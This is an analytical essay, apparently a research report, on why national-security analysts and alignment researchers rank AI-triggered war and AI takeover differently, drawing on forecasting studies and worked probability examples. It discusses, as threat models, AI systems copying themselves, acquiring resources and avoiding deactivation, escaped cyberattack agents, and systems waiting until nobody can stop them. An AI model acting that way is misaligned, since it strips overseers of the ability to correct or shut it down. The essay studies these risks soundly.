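- **Slow adoption.** Danzig thought AI's effect on the armed forces would depend mainly on how well they absorbed it.
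- **Easier wars.** Interviewees feared that AI would shorten the time for decisions, lower the political cost of fighting and make "riskless warfare" seem normal.
- **Authoritarian governments.** Rulers might use AI to watch citizens, suppress dissent or manipulate a population into supporting a war.
- **Exposure.** Neuberger worried that enemies would find American forces by detecting patterns in how they operate.

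Defence officials worry that slow adoption of AI leaves the armed forces behind their rivals. Many alignment researchers would see the delay as useful because they doubt that developers understand their systems, and it leaves more time to find faults.

Misaligned takeover is not on the list. Pruet and colleagues also set out twelve technical uncertainties that AI companies could help to resolve, and none concerns whether AI will pursue goals its operators did not intend. But their subject was relations between states, and the interviews presumably followed it. The leaders had heard of the danger. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it could not add four-digit numbers.

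When the organisers of the 2026 survey asked national security practitioners directly about loss of control, they took it seriously, so people's silence about a threat is a poor guide to what they believe.

### Systems that may not do what their designers intended

Alignment researchers usually start with an AI system rather than an enemy. They ask whether the behaviour its developers rewarded matches what the developers wanted, and what the system might do if the two differ. In this framing, a threat can arise even if nobody involved has bad intentions.

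Dubber and Lazar summarise two arguments that shaped this approach. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would pursue its own goals regardless of human welfare unless its designers gave it human values, because intelligence does not imply benevolence. Bostrom argued that people could not contain a superintelligence once it existed, so they would need strong controls beforehand. Engineers normally learn from failures, but on this view nobody would be able to apply the lesson of the most important one. This is a reason to study the worst case first, even if it is unlikely.

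Nuclear strategists also worry about irreversible failure, but they often judge a new risk by comparing it with existing ones. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who used to work on strategic stability for the US Joint Staff, took this approach in the other background paper for the Federation's meeting. He considered how risky AI would be in each of five functions of nuclear command and control: monitoring events, making decisions, planning, managing forces and directing them.

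Long considered maintenance and logistics among the safest uses of AI. Using it to advise a president was riskier, and having it redesign an attack already under way was among the riskiest uses. He thought AI could help warning officers combine infrared, radar and intelligence data, and that the risk of a false alarm was probably modest compared with the risk from today's partly automated system. In planning, AI might reduce the risk of mistakes such as the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

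An alignment researcher might ask instead how the warning system would behave in conditions unlike its training. Its data would include many missile launches but no nuclear missile attack, so good results on past launches would be weak evidence of how it would respond to a real attack or a convincing fake. The existing system has the same limitation, so Long's comparison is useful for deciding whether to replace it. But the replacement could make fewer mistakes on average and still fail in a nuclear crisis, so the alignment researcher's question is more useful for deciding how far to trust it.

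One of Long's examples combines the two approaches. He explained that the Soviet Union built its partly automated retaliation system because it had no clear rules for succession and little trust between civilian leaders and the armed forces. A leader in a similar position today might want an AI copy of their judgement to take over if they were killed. Long used the politics of such a regime to explain the appeal of an AI copy, but he also asked how faithfully it would reproduce the leader's decisions, which is an alignment problem.

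### The 2026 meeting on AI and nuclear risk

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting described the catastrophic risks of using nuclear weapons as "certain and comparatively well-understood", although New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired and recent events had reopened debates about deterrence. They described the risks of AI as uncertain, changing and spread more widely across military and civilian life.

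People can be certain of the harm nuclear weapons would do without knowing how likely anyone is to use them. Estimates of that likelihood vary enormously, even among people who accept the same history. Someone who ranks war first because its risks are certain may be comparing how well people understand war and AI takeover, rather than how likely each is.

Uncertainty is also a poor reason to rank a danger lower. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of a takeover this century is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The average is about 10%, higher than the 8% that nuclear experts in the forecasting tournament gave to a nuclear catastrophe.

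Participants recommended being specific about which AI system is under discussion, which nuclear function it would affect and what control people would keep. This is good advice for a defence ministry buying software, but it is harder to follow when discussing takeover, because the system may not exist yet and nobody knows which company will build it. Discussions that follow this advice will tend to be about AI that states put into existing weapons systems.

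The Federation's policy options reflect that focus and include limits on AI's role in launch decisions, special tests for AI in nuclear systems, and regular exchanges between developers and military operators. None is aimed specifically at takeover, even though the Future of Life Institute paid for the meeting. The meeting's subject and guest list seem to have influenced the options more than the funder's interest in advanced AI did.

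Several speakers attributed the "translation problem" to a lack of shared language, assumptions and incentives. They were talking about policymakers and AI developers, so their remarks apply only partly to security analysts and alignment researchers, but those groups also use words differently. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, "stability" and "instability" generally refer to conflict between states, according to its editors. A takeover without a war would not be instability in that sense, although the editors added that AGI could also disrupt economies and institutions. Similarly, "control" in "nuclear command and control" means leaders' authority over their forces, while alignment researchers usually use the word to mean the ability to correct a system or switch it off.

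In his background paper, Panda, a nuclear specialist, took superintelligence seriously and accepted that AI might have existential consequences for humanity. But he argued that the Cuban missile crisis and other dangerous moments were caused more by misperception, poor communication and badly run organisations than by the bomb itself. He therefore wanted AI developers and armed forces to pay attention to their safety culture as well as to alignment. He also suggested vetting the people who operate military AI, as the United States already vets people who work with nuclear weapons.

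He also warned that AI might never have a "Hiroshima moment" that makes its arrival obvious to everyone. President Truman seems to have kept doubting that the Soviet Union had the bomb even after American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Governments could take even longer to recognise a dangerous AI system inside a company's data centre, where there might be no explosion or fallout to detect.

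### Cyberweapons that slip out of control

Some dangers may get too little attention because they don't fit within any one profession. Dubber and Lazar argued that both AI safety researchers and military ethicists had neglected one such danger, AI agents that armed forces build to plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction. The ethicists wrote mostly about robots that kill people. They asked who would be responsible for a robot's actions, whether it might behave better than a soldier and whether it would tempt governments to use force more readily. Cybersecurity scholars mostly treated AI as an improvement to familiar methods of attack.

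According to Dubber and Lazar, states have two reasons to build such agents. Threatening another country's electricity, fuel or water is a powerful way to coerce it. An agent could also retaliate automatically if an enemy killed a country's leaders or cut it off from the internet, which might appeal to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. These incentives could lead governments to deploy agents before fully testing them. If an agent then escaped control, it would already be designed to attack essential services.

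This danger involves a state's motives, a weapon and a system that its owners cannot stop, so understanding it takes knowledge from several fields. It also fits neither category that security analysts and alignment researchers fear most. An escaped agent might cut off a country's electricity without starting a war or gaining lasting control over anything. A survey that asked people to choose between AI-triggered war and AI takeover would miss this danger.

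The claim of neglect is plausible, but it rests on a reading of selected works rather than a count of what each field publishes. Dubber and Lazar also defined catastrophe broadly, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the lower end. Alignment researchers trying to prevent the permanent loss of humanity's future may have judged smaller disasters less urgent rather than overlooked them. Governments have also become more attentive since the paper appeared, especially after AI agents broke into real systems in 2026.

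Dubber and Lazar wanted states to keep the agents away from rogue actors, develop AI that could defend against the agents, and maintain manual backups for essential services. These remedies would be familiar to security analysts, and states could adopt them without settling whether superintelligence is near.

### Who joins each field and who answers surveys

An alignment researcher may worry about takeover because their colleagues do, or may have chosen the field because they were already worried. Either would give the field a distinctive ranking of threats, but only in the first case would working in it have caused the worry.

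Selection also affects surveys. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament found experts by contacting people in universities, companies and think tanks, and by asking their professional networks to pass on the invitation. About 500 people applied, and research assistants checked whether they were experts. The organisers accepted more specialists in AI than in climate change because the tournament had more questions about AI. Karger called the group a "convenience sample" of people who were willing to take part for four months.

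*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 report that uses the tournament's forecasts, notes that participants typically spent dozens of hours on them. Few people would do that without a strong interest in the subject. Across all subjects, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, but that figure does not show how many of the AI experts had, and attending a meeting may mean little.

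A survey of specialists, including nuclear specialists, could mislead if the more worried ones are more likely to reply. Suppose a field has 1,000 specialists, of whom 200 put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and 800 put it at 1%. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second answer a survey, there are 100 replies from the first and 80 from the second. The median reply is then 20%, although the median specialist's estimate is 1%.

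Selection does not seem to have filled the tournament with careless forecasters. On short-range questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But this is a weak test of bias about takeover, since someone can forecast the next three years well and still be wrong about 2100.

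Karger said participants who thought one danger was likely also tended to think the others were. Nuclear experts did not stand out on nuclear war, as they would have if specialists simply exaggerated the danger of their own subject. Some people may think civilisation is more fragile than others do, which would raise their estimates for every danger without necessarily changing the order. Another possible reason, Karger suggested, is that people who expect rapid progress in AI also expect it to increase biological and nuclear risks.

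The security analysts who write about AGI are also a selected group. RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which helped commission the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is funded by RAND's own income and gifts from donors. These include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long supported work on AI safety. The editors let contributors choose their own definition of AGI and hoped to strengthen ties between communities. Despite the shared funding, contributors ranked threats differently. Brundage warned of accidents, misuse and war, while Fearon worried most about small groups with powerful weapons.

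### What framing can and cannot explain

A belief can have a social cause and still be true. Someone who believes that smoking causes cancer only because their parents were doctors is right. This applies to both communities, so showing that alignment researchers learned to fear takeover from their colleagues does not show that the security analysts' ranking is more accurate.

Framing can explain why a subject is missing from a meeting or a set of interviews, and why people misunderstand one another's terms. It is a less convincing explanation when people answer the same question differently. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters forecast the same outcomes and still disagreed after four months of discussion.

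The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a smaller study that gave participants even more time, roughly 50 to 100 hours. Some of the 22 participants were concerned about AI and others were sceptical. The concerned group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger thought they understood one another's arguments by the end, but their estimates hardly converged. So unfamiliar vocabulary and lack of attention cannot account for most of the gap.

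Framing could still affect how people judge arguments they understand. Karger and colleagues suggested that the tournament's participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

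Their forecasts are ambiguous evidence of a social effect, because anyone who expects the danger later this century would give ordinary short-range forecasts and high long-range ones. Overestimating other people's concern is better evidence, because people whose friends and colleagues mostly share their worry may come to think it is more common than it is.

The organisers also had superforecasters and experts discuss the questions within their own groups first, which might have hardened their views before the two groups met. But the gap already existed in the individual forecasts submitted before any discussion, so the discussions did not create the disagreement, though they may have helped to preserve it.

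Karger thought part of the disagreement in the smaller study came from beliefs that had little to do with AI, such as whether regulators usually respond well to new dangers. A person's profession could shape such beliefs. Nuclear specialists have studied more than eighty years in which governments avoided another nuclear attack, and may have learned that institutions usually cope with danger. The more that record was due to luck, the less it supports that lesson.

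## Which disagreement accounts for most of the gap

Security analysts and alignment researchers may disagree about when very capable AI will arrive, whether people could control it, which harms matter most and what counts as evidence. A disagreement is a crux if resolving it would change someone's conclusion. We can identify the cruxes by asking how far each side's estimate would move if everyone learned the answer to each question.

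### How to test a crux

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI systems will soon be able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down at 25%. The researcher would raise the catastrophe estimate to 32% if AI systems gained these abilities. To be consistent, the researcher must then lower it to 16% if they don't, because a quarter of 32% plus three-quarters of 16% is 20%.

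The answer would move the estimate up by twelve points or down by four. On the Forecasting Research Institute's scale, this would remove only about 3% of the researcher's uncertainty about the catastrophe. A question scores well if its answer is in doubt and would move the estimate a long way, so a question about an alarming event that hardly anyone expects scores badly.

The answer to a question can inform two people without narrowing the gap between their views. If bad news makes both more worried by the same amount, the gap doesn't change, and if it affects only the person who was already more worried, the gap grows.

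### Sceptics and concerned participants

The Forecasting Research Institute tested cruxes this way in April and May 2023, in a small follow-up to its 2022 tournament. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

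Over eight weeks the participants debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030.

The participants' main disagreement was over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that left most people alive and prosperous would not count. An AI-triggered war that ended humanity would count, because the organisers included any such catastrophe that would not have happened without new developments in AI. The study therefore measured disagreement about existential risk from AI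 as a whole and did not compare war with takeover.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. Views often change little in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars in such projects said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

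The question most likely to narrow the gap was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by the end of 2030, that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The organisers calculated the effect of learning the answer for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. In the middle pair, the sceptic's estimate was 0.2% and the concerned participant's was 22.9%. The answer would close about 5% of that gap, or roughly one percentage point.

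The gap would narrow mainly if evaluators found no such abilities, which would lower the concerned member of the pair's estimate to 19.4%. If evaluators did find them, the gap would widen, because that estimate would rise to 30.5% while the sceptic's stayed near 0.2%.

The table shows how some of the other questions would affect the median participant's estimate, which started at 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the sceptics.

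| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid deactivation | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
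| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The median concerned participant would not change their estimate in response to the evaluators' finding, partly because the group disagreed about what it would mean. One participant would have lowered their estimate from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a system that revealed such abilities without doing harm was probably aligned.

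The concerned group's reaction to a major war bears most directly on how people rank the two dangers. This group, the participants most like alignment researchers, thought a war between major powers would make an AI catastrophe much more likely. Their reasons are unclear because they spent at most ten minutes on the question. They may have expected the war to make developers careless or to involve AI weapons that could end humanity, or they may have seen it as a sign that the world was already going badly.

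The two groups agreed more closely about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low well-being caused by AI. The table gives each group's median forecasts, so the figures for separate periods need not add up to the total.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
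| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Many sceptics therefore expected serious trouble from AI, but much later. Neither group represents a profession. The sceptics were mostly generalist forecasters, and the organisers did not recruit security analysts as a group, so the study is better evidence about why careful people disagree over AI than about why a deterrence scholar would rank war first.

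### Question trees and recorded debates

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for better cruxes in *Conditional Trees* (2024). A conditional tree starts with someone's estimate of the probability of a distant outcome, here human extinction from AI by 2100, and branches at earlier events that would change the estimate. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, then turned the events the interviewees named into 75 forecasting questions. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

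Eight superforecasters gave an average estimate of 0.25%. They would multiply it by about 23 if AI caused large numbers of deaths and the response was ineffective, and by about 13 if AI systems were cutting many people off from their money, voting or the internet. AI involvement in nuclear arms would multiply it by only 1.5, and an AI arms race would leave it almost unchanged. The experts, whose average was 16.8%, would multiply theirs by 1.1 for an AI arms race, but they weren't asked about nuclear arms.

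Two developments that security analysts watch closely hardly affected these estimates. This doesn't make them unimportant, because the trees ended in extinction caused by AI, and an arms race would probably matter much more in a tree that ended in an AI-triggered war. The results also add less to the 2023 study than they seem to, since all eight superforecasters had taken part in it. Only four to six experts answered each question, and McCaslin and colleagues warned that one strong opinion could dominate an average.

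*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme, said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models sorted the premises of each argument into five kinds: definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

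The researchers then paired optimists about existential risk with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled the others. About 40% of these concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. Speakers often talked about present facts but seldom disagreed about them.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. Koçak and colleagues described the main division across the whole debate as design versus emergence. Optimists tended to see AI as something its makers shape and can control, while pessimists expected unforeseen abilities and failures.

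Counting disagreements doesn't show how much each one matters. Two people might disagree about ten causes that would barely change either one's estimate, and about one forecast that would reverse it. To find a crux, someone has to vary one belief at a time and work out how the estimate would change.

### Swapping one estimate at a time

In an invented example, a security analyst gives a 30% chance that very capable AI will exist this century and a 2% chance that it would take over if it did. An alignment researcher gives 80% and 15%. Multiplying each pair gives a takeover risk of 0.6% for the analyst and 12% for the researcher. Both put the risk of an AI-triggered war at 2%, so the analyst ranks war first and the researcher ranks takeover first.

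Suppose S adopts one of L's estimates and keeps its own for the other. The last column of the table uses a second version of the example, explained below, in which the risk of war rises with AI's abilities.

| Estimates | Takeover | War, fixed risk | War, risk rises with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| S's own | 0.6% | 2% | 2% |
| S with L's estimate of capability | 1.6% | 2% | 4% |
| S with L's estimate of takeover if AI is capable | 4.5% | 2% | 2% |
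| L's own | 12% | 2% | 4% |

If S accepts that very capable AI is 80% likely, S still ranks war first. If S instead accepts that such AI would have a 15% chance of taking over, S ranks takeover first. L's ranking also depends on the chance that such AI would take over. With S's estimate of that chance, L's figure for takeover would fall to 1.6%, and war would come first. With S's estimate of how likely very capable AI is, L would still rank takeover first, at 4.5%.

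The result is fragile when the risk of war is held fixed. If S had started with a 3% chance of takeover given very capable AI, accepting L's view of capability would put S's overall chance of takeover at 2.4% and reverse the order of the two risks.

Keeping the risk of war fixed is also unrealistic, because a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI has more reason to attack first. In the second version, both analysts put the risk of an AI-triggered war at 0.8% if AI stays limited and 4.8% if it becomes very capable. S's overall estimate is still 2%, but L's is now 4%. If S accepts L's view of capability, both risks rise and war still ranks first, by a wider margin. Even if S became certain that very capable AI was coming, S would put war at 4.8% and takeover at 2%.

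Changing which harm S counts can matter as much as changing an estimate. Suppose S keeps the same probabilities for war and takeover but counts only extinction. The tournament experts' forecasts implied that about 7% of nuclear catastrophes and 25% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. With those ratios, the probability of extinction is about 0.14% from war and 0.15% from takeover, nearly a tie. With the superforecasters' ratios, takeover is almost three times as likely as war to cause extinction.

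These results depend on the starting numbers. If S had agreed with L about the 15% but thought very capable AI only 10% likely, S would put takeover at 1.5%, below war. If S then adopted L's estimate of that likelihood, and changed nothing else, S would rank takeover above war. So which disagreement matters most depends on which estimates real analysts differ on.

### Capability and timing

Disagreement about timing could account for most of the gap, because someone who expects very capable AI only in the distant future has good reason to rank war first, whatever they think about alignment. In the 2023 study, the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The median concerned participant also gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before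 2070, compared with 2% for the median sceptic.

The median sceptic nevertheless thought it 90% likely that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant thought it 88% likely. In the 2026 surveys, security practitioners and leaders in existential-risk work also expected AGI at about the same time. Disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive therefore seems to explain little of the gap today, although it probably explained more when security scholars first wrote about AI.

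The remaining disagreement is about how long human-level AI would take to become a danger to everyone. Sceptics expected some important tasks to keep requiring people, robots to improve slowly and companies to take years to adopt new systems. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group. A long delay would also give people time to find and correct faults, so this apparent disagreement about timing may be about control.

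For example, ten of the 22 participants thought very fast economic growth would make an AI catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some thought such growth would mean that dangerous AI existed, while others thought it would mean that people had learned to control AI well enough to use it everywhere.

### Keeping control of capable AI

In the swap test, the estimate that reversed both analysts' rankings was the chance of takeover once AI is very capable. Real disagreement also appears to be greatest on this question, based on the 2023 study. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic about 0.02%. The medians for people deliberately using AI to cause extinction were 0.5% and 0.03%, respectively. Sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group,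 4% compared with 2%, that people would use AI to make most lives miserable, for example through a surveillance state.

The two sides disagreed much less about harm caused by people than about harm caused by AI. Sceptics thought AI might remain a tool, or that people and other AI systems would restrain it. They saw no strong reason to think dangerous goals were more likely than harmless ones, and they thought deception would take effort and risk exposure. Concerned participants pointed to instrumental convergence and thought one uncontrolled system might be enough to cause such harm.

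A security analyst who has spent a career studying states may accept that AI will often escape its operators and still expect governments to regain control each time. A government can send police to a data centre, cut off its electricity, arrest the people who help an escaped system or ask other governments to act. States have also fought off stronger conspirators than today's AI agents.

This view fits the 2026 survey, in which practitioners gave loss of control a much higher probability than extinction. On this reading, they differ from alignment researchers mainly over whether a loss of control would become permanent, which corresponds to the fifth of Carlsmith's six premises. But nobody asked the practitioners whether governments could regain control, and their lower estimate for extinction doesn't show that they expect this, because a permanent takeover might leave most people alive.

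Disagreement about control is the best-supported explanation here, though much of the support comes from generalist forecasters. It mostly explains why people disagree about how likely takeover is. Security analysts could agree with alignment researchers about that likelihood and still be more worried about war.

### The harm people count

In the swap test, analyst S nearly reversed their ranking when the one change was to count only extinction as harm. So the definition of harm could account for the whole gap between some pairs of people.

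In the 2023 study, the gap between the two groups' estimates depended strongly on how the outcome was defined. The concerned group's starting median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 250 times the sceptics'. The medians for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were 32% and 1%, a ratio of 32. The ratio for the wider set of bad outcomes before 2100 was less than 5.

Broader definitions raised the sceptics' estimates a great deal but did not narrow the gap in percentage points, which was 25 for the existential catastrophe, 31 for the deaths and 27 for the wider set. A shared definition alone seems unlikely to reconcile the two groups about AI.

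Both studies probably understate how much judgments of harm affect the professions' rankings. The organisers of the 2023 study told everyone which catastrophe to forecast. Koçak and colleagues found few disagreements about values in the debate over existential risk, but they compared optimists with pessimists on one subject at a time. That comparison would not reveal any disagreement with a general who thinks a war over Taiwan deserves more attention than human extinction.

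### The evidence people accept

Sceptics in the 2023 study thought long chains of theoretical argument were usually wrong about the future, because the world is complicated and tends to change slowly. Many reasoned that several things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiplied the probabilities. Concerned participants often reasoned instead that several things would have to go right for humanity to survive alongside something more capable. They compared AI to the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of many large mammals.

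These starting points could explain the whole disagreement about control. A 2% chance of takeover may seem too high to an analyst who gives weight only to what has already happened, while 15% may seem too low to one who accepts the theory. Replacing one standard of evidence with the other would therefore change the estimate that matters most in the swap test.

The groups also trusted different people. For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether like-minded people would change their minds. The median sceptic would not have changed their own estimate if leading alignment researchers had halved theirs. One sceptic explained that people who had not persuaded them so far would not necessarily do so later.

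The sceptics did not expect strong evidence to change their minds by much, so a lack of evidence was not the only reason for their doubts. In one scenario, an expensive AI system sought power, for example by hacking or taking control of a bank account, and its developers tried to disable it. The median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.2% after such an event. Two separate events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would have raised that estimate to only 1.3%.

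The incidents of 2026 resembled the hacking in that question, although they did not clearly meet its other conditions. If the sceptics accurately predicted their own reactions, their estimates would remain far below the concerned group's after such incidents. That counts against the idea that evidence alone explains the gap, and suggests that sceptics also expect people to respond well to danger. But people may be poor at predicting their own reactions. Several concerned participants expected new policies to make little difference, then lowered their estimates when governments began to pay attention.

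### What would separate the explanations

The most useful new evidence would come from running the swap test on real security analysts and alignment researchers. A survey could ask both groups to estimate the chance of very capable AI by a given date, the chance of a takeover if it arrives, and the chance of an AI-triggered war with and without such AI. If they differed on when AI would arrive but gave similar odds of a takeover once it did, timing would be the better explanation for the gap. Disagreement about control would explain it better if they expected AI at about the same time but gave different odds of a takeover.

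The same survey could then ask everyone to rank the dangers three times, first counting events that kill ten million people, then events that kill a tenth of humanity, and finally only permanent disasters. If security analysts moved takeover to first place in the last ranking, much of the gap would come from the two professions having different harms in mind. If they kept war first in all three, that difference would explain little of the gap.

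The 2026 survey of national security practitioners closed just before the first AI break-outs became public, so asking the same people the same questions again would show whether real incidents changed their estimates, and by how much. If their estimates rose for loss of control but not for extinction, that would suggest that they had been waiting for proof that AI could escape but still expected people to contain it.

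Events could also help to separate disagreement about timing from disagreement about control. If AI can do nearly all mental work by 2032, as the practitioners expected, security analysts who ranked war first only because they thought such AI was far away should change their ranking. Those who trust governments to contain it should still rank war first.

A serious escape would be harder to interpret. If several governments found and shut down a system that had copied itself across many countries, people who doubt that states can keep control should worry less. Some alignment researchers would worry only slightly less, because they expect the most dangerous systems to wait until nobody can stop them. Each side could write down in advance how much a successful or failed containment would change its estimate.
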